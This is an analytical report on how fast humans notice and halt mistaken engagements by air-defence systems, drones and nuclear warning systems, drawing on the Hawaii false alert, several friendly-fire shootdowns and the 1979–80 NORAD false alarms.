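The limits are upper bounds and don't show how long reports really take. The 15 minutes for a PINNACLE report start when the unit becomes aware of the event, so the total delay can be longer. If a crew needs ten minutes to realise that it destroyed a friendly aircraft rather than a missile, the command centre may hear of the mistake 25 minutes after the shot, even though the unit has met the limit.

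Several people handle the report on its way up. The operator tells the unit's watch officer, who is on duty to handle such events. According to the Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, a guide for Marine administrators, the watch officer makes the voice report, the commander judges whether the event is of national-level interest, and the operations staff draft the written report. The watch officer may want to ask air traffic controllers whether an aircraft is missing, and the commander may be asleep or on another call.

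Composing a report also takes time. A written Serious Incident Report has to cover injuries, the estimated cost of the damage, who is investigating, how local people may react and how much media interest is likely. The Marine order keeps the first call short by requiring only the time, place, unit and a general description, and it forbids units to delay the call to collect more facts.

An early report can repeat the operator's mistake. A crew that still believes it shot down a missile will report a successful interception, which may not seem urgent. Headquarters then hears about the engagement promptly but doesn't learn that anything went wrong.

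Units send PINNACLE reports directly to the national centre. If a unit does not recognise the event's importance, it reports instead to its service or to the combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function. Staff there watch for events of national-level interest and forward them with the right flag word, and a second time limit may then start. A Marine unit could take 30 minutes to call its service, and the service's staff could take another 15 to call the national centre, for a total of 45 minutes with both inside their limits.

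The military tests the system with exercises called WHITE PINNACLE, in which a report has to arrive within 20 minutes. According to the Semper Admin Portal, units log when they became aware of the simulated event, when they called and when the centre acknowledged the call. These logs measure the reporting stage directly, but a scripted event probably leaves less doubt about what happened than a real one. Nuclear alarms reach a president through separate, much faster channels.

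### Who may fire, and who hears of it first

How soon a commander learns of an engagement also depends on who has the authority to fire.

| Arrangement | When the higher commander learns of an engagement | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Central approval | Before the shot | The unit holds fire |
| Pre-delegation | Usually afterwards, from a report | The unit can fire under the agreed conditions |
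| Standing rules | Usually afterwards, from a report | The unit can fire if the rules allow it |
| Command by negation | When the subordinate announces the action, or during it | The subordinate goes ahead |

With central approval, the commander knows about every shot in advance, but the unit has to wait for an answer. The wait grows when several units call at once. If five batteries ask one commander for permission together and each call takes 30 seconds, the fifth gets its answer after two and a half minutes. The Patriot crews at Al Udeid had less time than that, about two minutes, for their whole engagement.

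Pre-delegation means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force under stated conditions. A captain who enters firing rules into Aegis before a battle pre-delegates to a machine. An admiral can pre-delegate to a captain, for instance by allowing the ship to fire at certain objects during the next 24 hours. The Patriot lieutenant at Al Udeid, who had control of the missiles before the attack began, was in a similar position.

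Standing rules apply to all units until somebody changes them. US rules allow and oblige commanders to defend their own units against an attack or a clear intention to attack. Air-defence units also have a setting that governs all other firing. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Headquarters can therefore protect unidentified aircraft without reviewing individual shots by moving every battery from "free" to "tight", but this works only once the message has reached all the batteries.

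Under command by negation, subordinates act unless their superior tells them to stop. In the US Navy, the officer in charge of a task force's air defence carries out the admiral's general intentions this way and keeps the admiral informed. The admiral is then on the loop, but supervises a person instead of a machine. If that officer is supervising an automatic weapon, both can veto its actions, but the admiral will usually hear of a wrong shot later than the officer does.

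Modern networks may shorten the reporting stage, because a distant general can see the same picture as the crew. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) worry that these networks also tempt leaders to direct units themselves, bypassing both local commanders and their own staff. In the nineteenth century, the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke gave subordinates general directives because armies had spread out too far for detailed orders, and Simonetti and Tripodi argue that networks remove this obstacle.

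If Simonetti and Tripodi are right, the same network that tells commanders about an engagement sooner could also make units slower to fire. A general who sees every engagement may start to insist on approving each one. Skipping the staff saves time, but partly by leaving out people who might have caught a mistake. Simonetti and Tripodi draw on history and military doctrine and do not measure delays, so how often this happens remains open.

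In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027, and a new combatant command needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry. That would change who equips these forces, but nothing in the mission so far takes the authority to fire or stop a weapon away from the commanders who use it.

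### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state by phone, radio and television of an incoming ballistic missile. Its staff recognised the error almost at once but took 38 minutes to correct it through the same channels.

The night supervisor had started a surprise drill at the shift change by playing a recording to the officers coming on duty. It contained both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". One officer later wrote that they had heard only the second phrase and believed the attack was real. When the software prompted that officer to confirm the alert, the officer clicked "yes". The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to supervise.

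James Wiley of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, described what happened next in remarks reprinted in Hawai'i Free Press' *FCC* (2018):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, showing staff that a real alert has gone out |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
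| 8:12 | The agency stops further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | They call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and writes the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction |

Time to awareness was therefore at most about two minutes, and at least 36 of the 38 minutes passed after people with the power to act understood the problem. Better displays or more attentive staff could have shortened the delay only slightly.

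The agency could cancel the alert, but cancelling only stopped equipment from sending it again. It didn't remove the message from phones or tell anyone that the danger was over. An air-defence crew has the same problem when its stop order blocks new launches but cannot reach missiles already in flight.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, written testimony from an FCC official, McGinnis (2018) notes that the checklist for the drill contained no procedure for telling the public that an alert was false. The staff had to work out what kind of message to send while calls from the public clogged their phone lines. The governor knew by 8:09 that the alert was false, but he did not retweet the correction until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password.

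Uncertainty about permission may have added to the delay. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it issued the correction after getting authorisation from FEMA. A FEMA spokesperson told Hawai'i Free Press that the state did not need approval and had held the authority since 2012. The call cannot account for much of the 38 minutes, since everyone on it agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. But staff didn't make the call until 22 minutes after the first phone sounded, and the correction went out 14 minutes after the official logged in.

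A person sent this alert, and it launched no weapon, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a military crew would react. It does show that partial automation can speed up a warning without speeding up its correction. Phone companies passed the alert on within seconds, and their systems gave them no opportunity to question it, while people had to improvise the correction.

Afterwards the agency added a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, and required two people to activate an alert. McGinnis thinks a second person's approval would have prevented the mistake, because only one employee believed the attack was real. The second approval also delays a genuine warning, though probably only by seconds if both people are in the room.

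### Getting the order to the weapon

Stopping a weapon usually requires less authority than firing it. On a US Army shooting range, for example, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire. Stopping a weapon is harder in combat, because a mistaken stop order could leave a ship undefended and an enemy might send a fake one. Crews therefore have to check that an order from outside is genuine, which takes time.

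The route a warning takes also affects how soon other units can act on it. Suppose a battery discovers a software fault that its neighbours share, and each handover of the warning takes two minutes. Sending the warning up three levels of command and back down three takes 12 minutes, plus the time somebody at the top needs to decide. A direct call to the neighbouring batteries takes two minutes. Unless they are under attack, those batteries could hold fire while they wait for headquarters to confirm the fault.

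What happens to missiles already in flight depends on which stop order the commander gives. In US air defence, a crew ordered to "cease fire" stops shooting but lets missiles in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if possible. "Cease fire" is therefore the wrong order when a missile is heading towards a friendly aircraft.

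Only some weapons, such as Patriot's missiles, can receive an abort command, so the crew cannot always obey a stop order. Even these weapons may not receive the command, because an enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Suppose the crew sends the command once a second and each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through. On average, the command arrives on the fifth attempt. If only three seconds are left, the chance that it arrives in time is about 49%. Even after ten attempts, there is an 11% chance that the weapon has not received it.

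Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. If it carries on, its owner cannot stop it, but if it aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. Oktenli proposes that a machine abandon a high-stakes action unless someone authorises it in time, which leaves the machine open to jamming. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he also argues that the check on authorisation should sit outside the AI system, ideally in hardware that the system cannot control, because an enemy who can manipulate the AI's inputs may be able to make it treat an action as authorised.

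Such a check would stop an unauthorised strike, but it wouldn't help the owner get permission through the jamming. An army that faces heavy jamming therefore has a strong reason to build weapons that need no link. Some drones in Ukraine instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot block. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

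### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to have had no link to an operator. The New York Times reported the case on 24 August, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the Times's findings. The drone seems to have missed the propane tanks it had selected and hit the wall of a nearby building.

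The evidence that software chose the target comes from wreckage, including two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. They contained small Nvidia computers, and investigators found no antennas for remote control. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that missing antennas alone would not prove that the drone chose its own target, since it could have been following a programmed route. Stronger evidence came from a computer that the Russians had not encrypted. It held terrain images and code which, according to the experts who examined it, showed that the software had learned to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

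ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a Czech television report, contrasts this case with earlier AI-equipped drones, which as far as is known needed an operator to confirm the target. In many of those, the software only took over steering for the last part of the flight, so an operator who lost the link at that point had already chosen the target.

If the investigators are right, the crew's last chance to prevent the deaths was before launch, because nobody could have stopped the drone after that, however quickly they noticed a problem. The crew would have had no video from it, so unless another drone was filming, they would have had to learn from other sources what it had hit. A drone flying at 100 km per hour takes 18 minutes to cover 30 km (the speed and distance are invented), which is easily long enough for people to walk into a place that was empty when the crew last saw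 it.

A working link might not have changed the outcome, because the operators had deliberately sent the drone to a gas station. Ukrainian officials say that gas stations and fuel tanks were among the intended targets of such drones. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) argues that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime. People made that choice before the launch, without time pressure. The three people were running for shelter, according to Moffett, and an operator with a camera might have seen them and turned the drone away. Some proposed rules would require an abort function, but it can save lives only if somebody is willing to use it.

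## Air-defence shootdowns whose timing is known

Investigations of mistaken shootdowns cover engagements from the first radar contact to the hit, with real weapons and crews who believed they were under attack. The cases below differ in how much of the engagement was automated, but in all of them a person could in principle have stopped the shot.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser shot the airliner down less than eight minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system.

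| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off and Aegis detects it |
| about 06:48 | An operator reports an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:49 | The ship begins to send radio warnings |
| about 06:50 | The captain first regards the aircraft as a possible threat |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the key that permits firing |
| 06:54:22 | Two missiles launch |
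| 06:54:43 | The missiles hit |

Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The operator who reported the military code had probably left the equipment receiving signals from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Other crew members then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact was descending towards the ship. Their consoles showed altitude only as a number, so they had to compare successive readings to see whether it was rising or falling.

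One officer said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the contact was about 10 nautical miles away. At the airliner's speed of roughly 380 knots, this gave the crew another minute and a half, during which they kept wrongly reporting that it was descending. Rogers's superiors agreed to the plan, but they relied on the ship's description of the target. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

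The failure occurred at the understanding stage. Fogarty's team suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. After launching the missiles, the crew had 21 seconds to discover the mistake.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence, as Shukla recounts in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026). The battery had queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal, and received no valid reply. American investigators thought the transponder was probably not working.

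The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that pausing could have allowed the system to classify the jet correctly, or given the crew time to check the track by other means. But little prompted the crew to pause. Missing communications equipment cut them off from the wider picture of the airspace, and their training had focused on generic threats, although nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that exercises involve so many simultaneous events that "all it trains you to do is just react".

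On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system itself played a larger part in this shootdown. It displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because the radars of neighbouring batteries had interfered with each other. A headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Public accounts describe this sequence but give no times for its steps.

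The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the unreliable IFF, the poor sharing of airspace information, and the system's largely automatic operation.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation but left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, an operator of a Tor, a vehicle-mounted short-range air-defence system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

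Iran's accident investigators traced the error to the crew's failure to realign the vehicle properly after moving it, which left its north off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an object approaching Tehran from the southwest, and the operator took it for a cruise missile.

According to the investigators' chronology, the operator reported the target about 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message never reached the command centre. About 20 seconds later, he fired a missile without having received an answer, and he fired a second 30 seconds after the first. The procedures required operators who could not reach their command to hold fire.

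Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian general whose force included the unit, first said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The official chronology gives the operator about 45 seconds, though Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the engagement. Both accounts come from Iran, which fired the missiles. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but complained that Iran had not provided evidence to support its explanation.

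The operator misidentified the target, and his report did not get through. A working link might have saved the airliner if the people at the other end knew which flights were departing. But the operator could have known without a reply or more time that he had no permission to fire.

### USS Gettysburg: how the crew came to fire

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to protect shipping from the Houthis. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, directed the group's air and missile defence. On 21 December the group made its first strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

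Shortly before midnight UTC, the Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18F Super Hornets as they returned to land. The first jet was lost, but its crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The chronology below combines Shukla's summary of the Navy's investigation with the Air Force Times account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
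| about 18:00 to 21:00 | The ship's connection to Link 16, the data network it shares with the jets, is down |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | It announces that it is engaging the first track and launches a missile |
| about 40 seconds later | It launches a missile at the second track |
| 23:25 | A member of the strike group's staff sees signs that a supposed cruise missile is friendly |
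| soon afterwards | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain has still not ordered the ship to stop |

Shukla puts the first launch at 23:24, while Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. In both accounts, the first launch came less than three minutes after detection.

The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to engage after his team identified the jets as cruise missiles, so Aegis did not fire by itself. The error involved a machine's picture of the airspace and the people who relied on it, which makes the incident weak evidence of how fast a crew can veto an automatic weapon.

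The first jet, passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, but the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

The misunderstanding had developed over hours. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and that its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Shukla adds that all the crew received from the briefing was a few slides on paper, and that the plan for the defending fighters was not among them. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike jets to air defence. This surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to express concern.

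The watch then changed while the last jets were returning. The Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and did not restore it until shortly before the engagement. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also faulty.

The ship's IFF equipment had also been failing. Shukla reports that it averaged eleven faults a day in the previous week, and that the crew did not report five failures and resets in the last five hours to the strike group. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know the system was not working.

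This ignorance changed what a missing reply seemed to mean. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half the unidentified contacts approaching a ship are friendly, and that enemy missiles never send a valid reply. If the equipment misses 1% of friendly replies, a silent contact has only a 1% chance of being friendly. If it misses 30%, the chance is 23%. A crew that wrongly believes its equipment is working will therefore be far too confident that a silent contact is hostile.

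*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, although the crew also had to recognise the contacts as aircraft they thought had landed. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the IFF and radar faults. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million fixing problems in Aegis.

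Two operators on the Gettysburg may have identified the jet correctly before the ship fired. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes that one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet and another recognised its radar. The second operator apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote early in 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed people with partial knowledge, so these details are less certain than the official findings.

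The official findings do agree with Eyer that people failed to speak up firmly enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and a lack of joint training. Forceful backup means insisting on a correction when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days.

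### USS Gettysburg: five minutes without an order

The officer who gave no order for almost five minutes was the battle watch captain, who kept watch for the admiral in charge of the strike group. He was not the Gettysburg's captain or a member of its crew. The group used command by negation, so Hodges could fire without asking, but either the admiral or the battle watch captain could have stopped the engagement "with a word", as Eyer puts it.

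The investigators found, in a passage Air Force Times quotes in full, that the battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order the Gettysburg to break off, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report of it at 23:25. That interval is therefore measured from when he could first have known that the ship was shooting at something. The first report described a defence against a cruise missile, which would have seemed normal after several hours of real attacks.

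Doubt arose within the same minute, when the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks" (blue marks friendly forces) on a contact that others had identified as a missile. Someone then called for the shooting to stop. Over the next few minutes word spread that this might be friendly fire, for which the Navy has the code word "Bittersweet", but no order followed.

The published findings do not establish when the battle watch captain heard the lawyer's observation or the radio call, or when he believed them. His time to awareness could have been a few seconds or several minutes, so the five minutes do not measure how long he hesitated after understanding the mistake. They do show that the group took far too long to turn its first doubts into an order.

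Once the first missile was in the air, only an order to abort it could have saved the first jet, and an order to prevent the second launch had to take effect within about 40 seconds. A later stop order could still have protected a third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire at.

Forty seconds leaves little time to pass a warning between people. In the invented example at the start, the operator needed 22 seconds from launch to stop an interceptor. Adding ten seconds for the lawyer to tell the battle watch captain, and another ten for somebody on the Gettysburg to pass his order to the captain, would bring the total to 42 seconds. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That conclusion is easier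 to accept if the admiral's staff should have questioned the first engagement as soon as the ship announced it, because the carrier was already guiding the jet in to land.

An earlier order might also have failed to get through. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

The aircrews understood the situation fastest. The first crew saw the launch and assumed that the missile was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, about a minute's flight at 300 knots. Its crew saw the first missile explode, called "Mayday" and knew at once that the next missile was aimed at them. But they could not stop the ship's attack themselves, and could only try to outfly the missile.

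The investigators called Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain to avoid questions about larger problems. The investigators did blame Hodges most, but they also criticised the admiral's staff, the training and the equipment. Many of their conclusions are blacked out in the public version, including those about who was held accountable.

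### The F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived. Central Command initially blamed Kuwaiti air defences without naming the weapon, and press reports later attributed the shots to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. No published official timeline shows what the shooter saw or whether automation contributed, so the case is not evidence for or against automatic air defence.

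### Was time the problem?

The table compares the four cases with usable times.

| Case | From detection to first launch | Mistaken for | Where the process failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | about 7 minutes | A fighter | Understanding |
| British Tornado | about 1 minute to decide | An anti-radiation missile | Understanding, after a wrong classification by the system |
| Ukraine International 752 | about 45 seconds | A cruise missile | Understanding, then communication with command |
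| Gettysburg | less than 3 minutes | A cruise missile | Understanding, then the order to stop |

The crews may have made mistakes because they had too little time, or wrong beliefs, poor training and broken communication may have caused the same mistakes even with more time. The total times alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The crew of the Vincennes had about nine times as long as the Iranian operator and still shot down an airliner, but all four cases are failures, so they do not show whether crews with more time usually do better.

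In three of these cases, the crew had extra time but did not use it to correct the mistake. Rogers gave his crew a minute and a half by waiting, and they became more convinced that they were under attack. The Iranian operator had another half a minute before his second missile, and the Gettysburg had 40 seconds before its second, although a crew that has already fired may be less inclined to look for a mistake. The Navy's investigators found that people across the Gettysburg's strike group had the information and time they needed to prevent the incident.

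The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for the first reading. If the British inquiry was right, the system would have reclassified the jet as it flew on, so waiting could have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had kept its mistaken belief. A delay might also have saved the airliner over Tehran, if somebody had restored contact with the command centre in the meantime.

A delay seems to help when new evidence is likely to arrive during it. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was already on the screens, so the crew mainly needed to read it properly. On the Gettysburg, waiting another minute for an IFF reply would not have helped because the system was faulty, but asking the carrier could have established whether the aircraft was friendly. The crew was unlikely to think of asking while they believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

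Time pressure still made these beliefs harder to correct. Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds from when he first regarded the airliner as a threat to when he decided to fire, and he was fighting gunboats throughout. With an hour to spare, all four crews would almost certainly have discovered their mistakes, but waiting even several minutes would have meant accepting a serious risk if the target had been what they thought it was. The subsonic missile in the earlier example reaches the ship 84 seconds after it appears over the horizon.

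On balance, the second reading explains more. All four errors began with a wrong belief, and in at least three of them the crew or its commanders had access to information, or a rule, that should have stopped the shot. The shortage of time mostly explains why nobody corrected the belief before firing. This judgment relies on investigators who already knew that the aircraft were harmless. A clue that looks obvious afterwards, such as a blue symbol on one screen, was one of many signals at the time, and some of the others did come from missiles.

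### Why the cases give no failure rate

Investigators may spend months on a shootdown, but often only the crew hears about a mistake that an operator notices in time. Suppose crews mistook 100 friendly aircraft for enemies and corrected the error in 95 cases. Supervision would have worked 95% of the time, but the public would know of five shootdowns. If crews had made only six such mistakes and corrected one, the public would still know of five shootdowns, although supervision would have worked only 17% of the time.

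Near misses may be frequent. In early December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and the US military began investigating whether friendly fire was the cause, without ruling out enemy fire or mechanical failure. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that a US official told CNN near-fratricides had been "common" there, because aircraft defending ships have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to shoot down. The official gave no number. The public knows about the third Super Hornet near the Gettysburg only because the ship fired at the other two.

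## Warning of nuclear attack

A nuclear missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, much longer than any of the engagements described above. But the warning has to pass through several command centres before reaching the president, who alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. An order to retaliate then has to reach the missile crews before the attack destroys their missiles.

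### From launch to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen if Russia launched land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The times it gives are estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

| Minutes after launch | Step | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust and send the data to warning centres | Machines |
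| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | People |
| 4–9 | Staff contact the president and any advisers they can reach | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | People |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update where they will land | Machines, with people confirming the attack |
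| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | People |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code | People |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and sends the launch order | People |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | People |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos in a programmed sequence | Machines |
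| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

On this schedule, the president hears the options before the radars have confirmed the attack. The confirmation matters because satellites sense heat while radars detect solid objects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. American procedures require both kinds of evidence before officers assess a warning as a viable threat, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress requested.

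Estimates differ on how much of the half-hour the president has to decide. Blair's schedule allows seven minutes after the briefing, and the Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate less than ten. Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, puts it at two or three minutes at best, and adds that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false. The estimates may differ partly because they start counting at different points. If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, Blair's schedule leaves the president two minutes to decide after confirmation.

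Missiles from submarines leave much less time. The Congressional Research Service says that those launched close to American shores might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes. In Blair's sequence, the first American missile launches five minutes after the president's decision, and the last has left after ten. To launch anything before impact, the president would have to decide by minute 10, just as the briefing ends. Launching everything would require a decision by minute 5, when staff may still be trying to reach the president. Blair also thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably escape detection.

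These deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch the ICBMs before they are destroyed. American missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and in Blair's schedule they begin firing at minute 35 at the earliest, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Chambers and colleagues therefore stress that a president can always wait. They still advise keeping the option of a quick launch, because an enemy who cannot count on destroying the ICBMs in their silos is less likely to try. The president might also fear that an attack would kill the country's leaders or cut their communications before they could give any order. The time pressure results partly from a policy meant to deter an attack, and a country with fewer weapons that could survive one would face more of it.

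### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

False warnings were routine in 1979 and 1980, and officers dismissed most of them at a low level. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of emergency conference call. Duty officers at the command posts held the lowest-level calls. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 to evaluate detections that might have been a threat to North America, as well as thousands of routine calls. The second level included senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders convened four of these calls in 1979 and 1980. The third level would have included the president, but no such call had ever taken place.

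On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar produced a high-confidence report that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the warning. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a higher-level call, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom noted that staff could have put the president on the line instantly, but the data would have been too uncertain for him to make a confident decision.

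Five weeks later, on 9 November, simulated data from a test appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. The data showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Within a minute, officers at other command centres noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A second-level conference ruled the warning false in less than six minutes. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report on the incident from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

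The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had somehow transferred its data to the live display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Other accounts usually blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews also boarded their aircraft and missile crews went on the highest alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's report is closer to the event, though he had reason to reassure the president.

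A faulty computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent its command posts a test message stating that zero missiles were on their way, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, allows a reconstruction:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, sees two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200 |
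| less than 2 | It orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines, and the duty officer convenes a conference |
| 32 | The conference, by then at the second level, ends |
| 33 | The bomber alert ends |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight. As with the Hawaii alert, ending it took much longer than recognising the mistake. The duty officer called the second-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but under the standing procedures for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

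The engineers then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced the same error. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD's screen had shown nothing wrong in either case because it received its data by another route. Its staff could not see what the faulty equipment was sending elsewhere, and NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

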